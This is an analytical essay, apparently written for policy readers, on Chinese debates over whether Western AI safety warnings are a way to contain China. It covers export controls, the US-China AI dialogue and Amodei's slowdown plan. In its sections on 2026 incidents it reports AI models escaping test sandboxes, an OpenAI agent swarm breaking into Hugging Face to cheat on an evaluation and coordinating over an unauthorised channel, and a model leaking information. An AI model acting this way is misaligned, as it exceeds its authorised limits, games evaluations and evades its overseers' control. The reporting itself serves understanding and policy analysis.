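# How Chinese advocates of AI risk talks answer the charge that Western safety concern is meant to contain China

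## The talks, the technology restrictions and the people who disagree about them

Many people in China suspect that Western warnings about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence are, like American limits on chip sales, a way to slow China's technological rise, whether by intent or in effect. This suspicion, here called the containment claim, is a particular problem for the Chinese scholars, scientists and former officials who publicly favour talks with the United States about those risks. They have to explain to a doubtful audience at home why China should discuss the dangers of AI with a government that is also trying to limit how much AI China can build.

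### Vocabulary

The warnings mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, mentions attacks on critical infrastructure, help with making dangerous pathogens, and AI systems that escape human control.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers and operators don't intend and can't stop. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives the example of an AI agent that attacked the servers of the software platform Hugging Face on its own, and cites a British count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents up to August 2026. The most severe form is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over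 the future. Someone can take the smaller cases seriously and still think this one far-fetched. Judging by their public statements, the Chinese and US governments have discussed nuclear weapons, accidents and misuse, but not extinction.

Translation adds a difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, in the sense of preventing accidents, and security, in the sense of protection against enemies. When an American official calls for more AI safety, Chinese readers have to work out from context whether the subject is faulty software or national defence. The same word can also appear in the US government's reason for withholding chips, which is national security.

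### The chip controls

When the American and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI risk, in May 2024, China had been under American chip controls for nineteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, has been widening its limits on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the course as uneven but with a clear long-term direction. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered the trained parameters of some models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

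Chinese companies can still buy some American chips. The best one they can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said few Chinese orders had come in because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

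The most recent tightening covers rented computing. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears that chips sent there end up in China. It formally withdrew most of the old Diffusion Rule as well.

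American technology controls give Chinese officials some reason to wonder about the motives behind American requests for AI safety. Morrison Foerster, which writes for companies that have to comply with the controls, describes them as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese firms can get for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. The latest rule, which cut off access to rented chips, took effect the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. None of this settles what American officials really believe, since a government can sincerely fear both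 a rival and an accident.

Americans outside government also sometimes combine calls for AI safety with support for technology restrictions. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay that urged slowing frontier AI development while keeping chip restrictions on China.

### The official talks

Chinese and American officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and how the world might govern it, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. That is still the firmest agreement the talks have produced, and it covers one use of AI that neither side much wanted to defend.

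The talks then stopped. After Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan in 2025 and both governments said they would keep cooperating on AI, but no formal discussion of risks followed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called this a two-year freeze.

Relations thawed when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The previous month Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that it raised concern at high levels in both countries. The two sides described the dialogue differently. Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Before the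 summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, which could cover much more than Bessent's aim. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

The talks eventually took place within a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. Greer had said that export controls were not on the agenda. Chinese participants told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, that time for the AI discussion had been very short and that the specifics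 would have to wait until November.

At the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they match almost word for word except for the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but here it is Trump's preferred word for AI, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about such systems. In both texts, the governments also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

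Wang Zhiyuan, who wrote the Huxiu article, suggests that the urgency for such a channel came from a near miss in the spring, which CNN reported two days before the New York meeting. An American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot had produced a false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Wang admits that neither government has linked the episode to the agreement, and he infers the connection from the timing. He also notes that the agreement leaves questions open, above all who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

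Nine days before Trump and Xi's next summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent gave a speech on the purpose of the dialogue. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plan was for the two countries to share methods for testing models and set up a direct alert channel while continuing to compete. Bessent said after the summit that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the public side of the summit was less harmonious.

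It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has met since September. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") that the next round was still due in November. As of early December, there seem to be no reports that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

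### The proponents

Unofficial talks continued while the official channel opened and closed. In a Track II dialogue, experts from two countries meet without their governments. (If officials join in a private capacity, it is called Track 1.5.) The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The series began in October 2019, three years before the chip controls. Its output includes three reports on terminology alone, which suggests that much of the work is agreeing on what words mean.

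CISS is the most common affiliation among the proponents. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, and her colleague Sun Chenghao wrote essays for the centre's June 2026 report on AI in China and the United States. A third CISS scholar, Zhou Bo, made the most modest case for talks in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), saying that as long as the two countries are talking, "that's a good thing".

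Other proponents include Cai Cuihong, at Fudan University in Shanghai, who has written about the terms on which China could accept cooperation. Zhao Hai, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called for official AI talks to resume at the January 2026 meeting in Davos, four months before they were agreed. In an essay published during the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, said that loss of control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other problems. Concordia AI also belongs on this list, partly because many foreigners learn what the others have written from its English-language newsletter.

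Several of the best-known figures belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started work in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing institutions, with a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not seem set up to test models at home.

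It is uncertain how much the Chinese government supports the association. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claims of official support credible, but could not establish the exact relationship. They suspect the government supports it more to gain a seat at international talks than out of fear of catastrophe, since the Chinese leadership's immediate priority is economic growth. The association's names fit that reading, since the English one puts safety first and the Chinese one (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before *anquan*.

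### The sceptics

The sceptics cannot be listed by institution in the same way. They are a loosely defined group that includes writers in state media, nationalist commentators and part of the technology community. State media do not all take the same position. Just before the Beijing summit, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, named AI safety as a challenge that China and the United States share. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue should discuss"), judged cooperation more likely than it had been a few months earlier and proposed an agenda for it, beginning with a shared definition of a major risk.

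Wang's Huxiu article is a fair example of the wariness in the technology world. He does not oppose the talks, but he worries that one side might end up defining a serious threat for both. He is also confident about China's position. He notes that on a popular ranking in which users compare answers from two models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means it would win about 55 per cent of comparisons. The ranking measures which answers people like, so it is a weak guide to who leads in areas such as cyberattacks. His confidence still matters for the containment claim, because a reader who believes that China has nearly caught up will probably find a call for caution from the leading country more suspicious than a reader who thinks China is years behind.

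### What kind of evidence there is

The proponents' publications are not official policy. Concordia AI says this of the expert views it collects, but adds that they help shape the debate inside China. Some proponents work for state institutions and several advise the government, so their articles probably stay within what the authorities will tolerate, but this doesn't show what the leadership thinks.

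The other limitation is that much of this writing is in English, and some of it addresses Washington directly. Near the end of her essay in the CISS report, Xiao tells American policymakers that they need "a shift in mindset", because not every aspect of AI governance belongs in a framework of "technological containment". She uses the sceptics' own word, but she is asking Americans to stop containing China, not telling Chinese readers that their suspicion is mistaken. An argument like this can show how a proponent thinks about the charge, and sometimes lets us infer how they would answer it. Replies written in Chinese for Chinese readers who hold the suspicion are stronger evidence, but there are fewer of them.

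## The claim that safety concern is a way to contain China

An early version of the containment claim appeared in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Some people in China suspected that the leaders in AI wanted to keep everyone else from advancing. The letter offered little support for this suspicion. It did not mention China, and no Chinese company had yet built anything as strong as GPT-4, so a Chinese laboratory could have complied fully and used the six months to catch up.

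The sceptics got much stronger evidence in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed a plan that combined a slowdown with chip restrictions on China and said openly that he expected the restrictions to hold China back.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but now he thought that even an extra year or two, used well,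 could greatly reduce the risk.

He arranged the plan in three steps (evaluators, coordination among democracies, coordination with everyone else), but it contains at least six separate requests:

- Slower capability gains. Companies would go on training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe.
- Outside evaluation. Every frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
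- Coordination among companies in democracies. They would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- No advanced chips or chipmaking equipment for China. Amodei also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports. He asked for action against distillation too, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.
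- Preservation of the American lead. Guancha (2026), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* ("Whether or not AI hits the brakes, China always gets dragged in"), cites a Reuters report that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.
- Eventual cooperation with China, under strict verification. Amodei worried that the United States might hold itself back in the belief that China was doing the same, and then find that it wasn't.

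In Amodei's plan, how long democracies can slow down for safety depends on their lead over China. If the best American model were six months ahead of the best Chinese one, American companies could delay by up to six months before a Chinese rival passed them. Amodei wants a year or two, so either China has to slow down as well, which he thinks will be hard to arrange, or the American lead has to grow. He would widen it with chip restrictions. If the government and the companies carry them out well, he wrote, "they would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes this sentence and counts twelve mentions of China in the essay.

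Gongfu Caijing (2026), a finance commentator on the Phoenix news site, put the condition more bluntly in *三大巨头，紧急刹车* ("Three giants slam on the brakes"): I can slow down, but first you have to let me leave you far behind. The commentator also took the dangers seriously and called the essay a howl of despair.

This is the strongest form of the containment claim. Unless China joins in, American companies can be careful only while they are ahead, so anyone who wants them to be more careful has a reason to hold China back. A Chinese reader can think Amodei is sincere, believe everything he says about the swarm of agents, and still conclude that the plan makes America safer by holding China back.

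### How China answered

The foreign ministry's reply was fairly mild. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. He wanted all parties to work together. In the remarks the press quoted, he objected to the rivalry but did not dispute the danger.

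Reports differ on what prompted the commerce ministry's comments. Stan writes that the ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". The Associated Press connects the comments to a warning from three American security agencies a few days earlier that Chinese developers were distilling American models on a large scale. The Associated Press account seems more likely, because China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) had already answered threats of sanctions over distillation in July, accusing Washington of politicising technology and stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts. If so, the ministry was defending Chinese companies against an accusation of theft, and its comments are little evidence of its views on AI safety.

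State media were much harsher. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes an editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial argued that Amodei wanted to curb China's AI with technological barriers and a monopoly on regulation, and to shut China out of global AI governance. A commentary in Beijing Daily, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script", 2026), compared the essay to a call for "anti-involution", the Chinese term for ending self-defeating competition, and said that it had unmasked some people in American technology.

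Even the Global Times editorial, which attacks the American plan, contains an argument that proponents of talks could use. It warns that leaving China out would raise the risk of loss of control in AI development around the world. This objection only makes sense if loss of control is a real danger.

Hu Xijin (2026), in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn the AI frontier slowdown into a cage for China's AI development"), makes the same separation more clearly. Hu is a former editor of the Global Times and one of the country's best-known nationalist commentators. He had noticed people in Chinese technology circles following the reasoning in Amodei's essay and treating it as an attempt to protect humanity. He says he respects them and also believes Amodei wants to remove the risk, but he thinks Amodei is trying to hold back Chinese AI at the same time. Hu estimates that Chinese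 models are only three to six months behind and much cheaper. He argues that American companies therefore need China to slow down too, and that they are asking their government to make this happen because they cannot do it through the market.

Hu's concession that Amodei is sincere carries some weight, because Hu wrote for a Chinese audience and had no reason to be generous to someone he calls the most anti-Chinese figure in American AI. It also changes what the proponents have to answer, since defending Amodei's sincerity would not address Hu's objection.

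### The "Hongmen banquet"

The most detailed Chinese version of the claim is an article by Li Yuhua, first published on the WeChat account Dixian Siwei and republished by Huxiu on 17 September. Its headline calls the slowdown a "Hongmen banquet" for China, a Chinese term for an invitation that is dangerous to accept and awkward to turn down. The term comes from a feast at Hongmen in 206 BC, where the warlord Xiang Yu hosted his rival Liu Bang and Xiang's adviser planned to kill Liu.

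Li begins by asking what each of the American companies would gain. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, and investors were discussing a stock market value of about $2 trillion, so it needs demand for AI to stay high. But it would benefit from less pressure to train the next model, because if new models came out less often, it would have longer to earn money from the ones it already sells. And if governments adopted its safety methods as the standard, Anthropic would be in what Li calls the position of a referee, and its past spending on safety would become an advantage over its competitors.

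In Li's account, OpenAI needs time because the income from its models may not keep up with the chain of borrowing and building it has helped set off, which includes a guarantee of up to $105 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia for data centres in Ohio. It can't slow down alone because Anthropic, Google and xAI would overtake it. Li describes this as a prisoner's dilemma that a shared slowdown would solve, since everyone would be better off stopping but nobody dares to stop first.

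Elon Musk's companies give him several interests. His AI company, xAI, is behind and would benefit if the leaders waited. His rocket company, SpaceX, rents computing power to Anthropic and would benefit if demand kept growing. His car and robot businesses compete with the AI laboratories for chips, electricity and engineers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, is on the other side of the argument and accused the big laboratories of wanting to form a cartel. Li attributes this to self-interest too, since expensive audits would keep out the start-ups that venture capitalists invest in.

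All of this is plausible, and much of it is well documented. But almost every interest this part of the article describes concerns competition among Americans rather than with China. Anthropic wants an advantage over OpenAI, xAI wants to catch up with both, and Sacks wants room for newcomers. Such interests may explain why these people spoke up when they did, but they aren't evidence that anyone was targeting China. Li also finds selfish reasons both for supporting the slowdown and for opposing it, and a search for such reasons among billionaires would probably succeed whatever position they took.

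The last part of the argument concerns China and goes roughly as follows. Amodei compares a speed limit for frontier AI to the US-Soviet talks that limited strategic weapons. Neither the United States nor China would trust such a limit without verification, which would mean testing models, monitoring computing power and letting in outside inspectors. American companies already have their own standards for much of this work, so those standards could become the template for everyone and would restrict how far China could catch up. If China refused to join, the United States could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety.

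Limits on computing power are an example of how this might work. A cap on the computing used for training would probably hurt American companies first, because they have more of it. But inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres to monitor the cap would learn how many China has and perhaps where it got them, which is what American export control officials would most like to know.

The comparison with arms control only partly supports Li's argument. The Soviet Union helped write those limits as an equal, and the first agreement, in 1972, left it with more missile launchers than the United States. This history suggests that a rival can limit an arms race without accepting second place, provided it helps write the rules, so Li's argument is strongest if China joins the negotiations late.

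### Four charges and the evidence for them

Li, Hu and the Global Times make four accusations: that the safety concern is insincere, that the measures hold China back, that American standards become everyone's, and that China is trapped because it is bound if it joins and blamed if it refuses. The evidence is much stronger for some of these accusations than for others.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) contains the fullest collection of arguments for the motive charge. Its reporters note that Amodei published the essay the day after the press disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, that Anthropic was still signing enormous contracts for computing power, and that OpenAI had released a new model days before endorsing the slowdown. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing,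 told them that a safety slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership.

Some Americans share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares. He argues that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, which would be a fair complaint even if Amodei were completely sincere. He does not conclude that the safety concern is fake.

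A policy paper that Anthropic published on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, is more relevant to China than the share sale. According to Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, the company advised Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development and described a future in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is about as much extra time as Amodei asked for in September. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the paper shows that Anthropic wanted to hold China back four months before it proposed slowing its own work.

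Still, the paper is a problem for the charge that safety is a cover for containment. People need a cover only for aims they want to hide, and Anthropic had already stated this aim in public before Amodei repeated it in the essay. Hu himself says that the aim is open. The evidence suggests that Amodei is motivated by both fear of AI and fear of China, and there is little sign that he invented one to disguise the other.

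The effect charge is the best supported, because Amodei agrees with it. He expects the restrictions to slow China, and there is some evidence that they could. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually brings out a major release every six months. It expects the gap to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is a company's forecast for the worst case, so it may turn out too gloomy. But remote access is one of the things Amodei wanted to restrict, and the American government did restrict it in November. (Nothing shows that he caused this, and the chip controls are four years older than his essay.)

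The chip restrictions in Amodei's plan hold China back, but its safety measures, evaluators inside American companies and slower American training, would on their own help China to catch up. So the charge that the plan has the effect of containing China is right about the restrictions and wrong about the safety measures. Someone defending AI safety talks in Beijing could accept the charge in full and ask for the safety measures without the restrictions. Amodei is not offering that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) summarises his international step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

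The order of steps in the plan gives the sceptics a good argument about rules. Companies in democracies would agree on standards before coordination with China began. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, but his example of an outside evaluator is METR, an American organisation. American practice has also already started to move into policy. By November the White House had published an accord that, by his description, recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators for the whole industry. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the Global Times that tests and audits would in practice slow competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them.

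The charge about rules, however, is still a prediction. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would apply to the United States, and the official dialogue has so far produced no standard for China to accept or refuse. The problem may first appear if the two sides try to agree on what counts as a major risk, as Yuyuan Tantian wants them to, because whoever defines the risk has a large say in which models count as safe.

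The charge that this is a trap depends on what would happen to China if it refused. Hu complains that Western media began to call Chinese open-weight models especially dangerous as soon as the essay came out, and he takes this as moral pressure. In October, the American legal scholar Peter Salib proposed a more substantial threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling", and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their AI. A Chinese sceptic could read this as a clear statement that China would be penalised for refusing. But Salib wants the deal to be mutual, because he thinks China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He would pressure China to join, but not on the terms that Li fears. He is also only one scholar, and neither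 government has adopted his idea.

In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to the computing power that frontier models need. Amodei's essay does not give Beijing much of an answer.

### Trump's objection

The main difficulty for the containment claim is that the American president opposed the slowdown. On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Li reports that he also said China would gain the most from a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country would lose its advantage under a moratorium. Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic's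 AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd.

They reason that if the leader slows down and the pursuer doesn't, the gap closes. Amodei told CBS News that a China that refused to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. But if the slowdown were an American scheme to keep China behind, one would expect the people most determined to do that to like it, and most of them seem to think it would help China catch up.

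The Global Times published a reply within days, Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, which cited Chinese experts who said that both American camps want the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that the officials want to uphold American hegemony, while the companies talk about slowing down to put pressure on China. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, said that politicians and technology companies agree that American hegemony depends on winning at AI. Li called the danger of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments have not given them a decisive lead. Qi supports this with a figure from the 2026 Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, which puts the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones.

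This has some merit, since Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead. They disagree about whether it can do so while slowing down. The plan also has two parts, which partly explains why both Trump and the Chinese critics attacked it. Trump objected to the slower training and the Chinese critics objected to the chip restrictions, and both objections may be right.

But this reply replaces the original claim, that calls for AI safety are a way to contain China, with a broader one. Qi's article claims that Americans of all opinions want to lead in AI, which is mostly true and which nobody denies. That isn't specific to AI safety, since it applies equally to people who think the safety worries are nonsense.

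The argument also has a logical problem, because an observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If Americans who want to slow down AI and Americans who refuse to are both said to be containing China, neither position is evidence of containment. The Global Times therefore cannot draw much support for the claim from both Amodei's essay and Trump's rejection of it.

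Ma made one testable prediction. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. On 30 November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training. This is the kind of thing Ma said would not happen, although one delay at one company is not an industry slowdown, and a determined sceptic could attribute it to the coming share sale.

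Each of the other charges can also fail on its own. The effect charge would weaken if Washington relaxed some chip controls in return for safety measures it could verify, or if companies like Moonshot kept to their usual schedule without foreign computing power. The rules charge would weaken if Chinese scientists helped write the tests that both countries used. The trap charge would be hard to maintain if the United States accepted the same inspections it wanted from China and China could refuse the deal without facing new restrictions.

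## The reply that a self-interested warning can still be true

In their first reply to the containment claim, Chinese advocates of AI risk talks grant that American companies want to sell their products and that American officials want to stay ahead of China, but they deny that these motives make the danger of AI unreal. A company that sells burglar alarms has an interest in telling people about burglaries, but burglaries still happen. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

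The reply addresses only the charge about motive, so a reader who accepts it can still object to the chip controls or to rules written in Washington. Proponents rarely state it outright. More often they criticise American motives and cite American evidence in the same article, and the reader has to infer how the two fit together.

### Critics of containment who believe in the danger

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua comes closest to stating the reply. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, an English essay for the website China-US Focus, reports a wide belief in China that "behind the security-oriented narrative lies a strategic intent to contain China's development". Without disputing this belief, she argues that when an AI system escapes control, the damage can cross borders whatever either government intended, so the two countries should base limited cooperation on a shared understanding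 of risk rather than wait for trust. She admits that this goes against Chinese diplomatic habit, in which trust normally comes first.

Her argument takes for granted that both countries already see some of the same risks, such as loss of control in military systems. A sceptic who suspects the Americans of exaggerating those risks would first want evidence for that assumption.

*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, who spoke to the Global Times on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Xin said American politicians worry that China will catch up if the United States slows down or regulates more. As a result, he said, they focus more on containing China, and safety and long-term risks "are in danger of being pushed aside". He warned that a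 winner-takes-all race would leave the major powers without the basic coordination and safeguards they need to keep pace with the technology.

Xin's claim that containment is crowding out safety almost reverses the sceptics' charge that safety is a cover for containment. That is probably because he had in mind Trump and the Speaker of the House, who had both spoken the day before about keeping the lead over China. His complaint only makes sense if the neglected dangers are real. Still, this is an inference. Xin did not discuss whether American safety concern is sincere, and he was speaking to an English-language newspaper for foreign readers, so the interview is weak evidence of what he would tell a sceptic in Beijing.

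In the article around the interview, Chen argues more directly that declaring a winner clearly would not make shared AI risks any less real. The evidence comes from the American companies themselves, including OpenAI's statement of 1 September that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack capability on the company's own scale. That same month, the newspaper also published experts who called the companies' fears an excuse for disappointing investments.

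The American studies group at the think tank CICIR wrote *The Great Changes in the World* (13 May 2026) for Chinese readers, which makes it better evidence. The English version is a translation. The essay is mainly about how China and the United States can live together in what it calls a "strategic stalemate", and AI is one of several topics. According to Concordia AI's summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay bases its case about AI on the International AI Safety Report and on Anthropic's model Mythos. It concludes that only China and the United States have the capacity and standing to lead the world towards effective governance.

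The two pieces of evidence come from different kinds of source. The International AI Safety Report is a research review by about a hundred experts from many countries, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and no AI company controls it. Most of what was known about Mythos in May came from Anthropic. CICIR, a Chinese state think tank writing in Chinese, was therefore willing to treat an American company's account of its own product as evidence. Concordia AI's summary gives a sceptic no reason to do the same. CICIR also has its own interest, since a danger that only two countries can manage makes China the equal of the United States.

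Three weeks later, another CICIR author, Li Yan (2026), used the same model to support the containment claim. In the English-language essay *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan accepts that models like Mythos could break into financial, energy, telecommunications and defence systems. But Anthropic had given access only to selected users, including the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google, an arrangement Li Yan describes as an exclusive club and a step up in technological containment.

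The two CICIR essays are compatible. A model can be too dangerous to publish, and withholding it can still leave China without the tools that American companies use to repair their software. This is awkward for advocates of talks, because the more dangerous a reader believes Mythos to be, the more China's exclusion matters. Persuading sceptics that the danger is real may make them more suspicious of the people who control the model.

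### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which is widely used media software, and that it escaped a restricted test environment and put information on the open internet. One Chinese reaction to the announcement was that "collecting protection money makes money too". Outsiders could check only some of Anthropic's claims because, as Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* explains, most of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired and the company could not publish the details. Singapore's cybersecurity agency asked the boards of all critical infrastructure operators to reassess their defences, which shows that a third government took the announcement seriously, though not that it had tested the model.

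The evidence improved in July because this time the report came from a victim. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend and reached some internal data and passwords (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know whose system it was or which model it used.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that it had not released. It had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI found no sign that they had any larger aim than cheating on the test.

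Three outside investigators (two from the research group METR and one from another group, Redwood Research) then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the models had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

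The incident became a popular story in China because of how Hugging Face investigated it. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on its own computers, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack, while its security team and its own automated systems detected and stopped the intruder.

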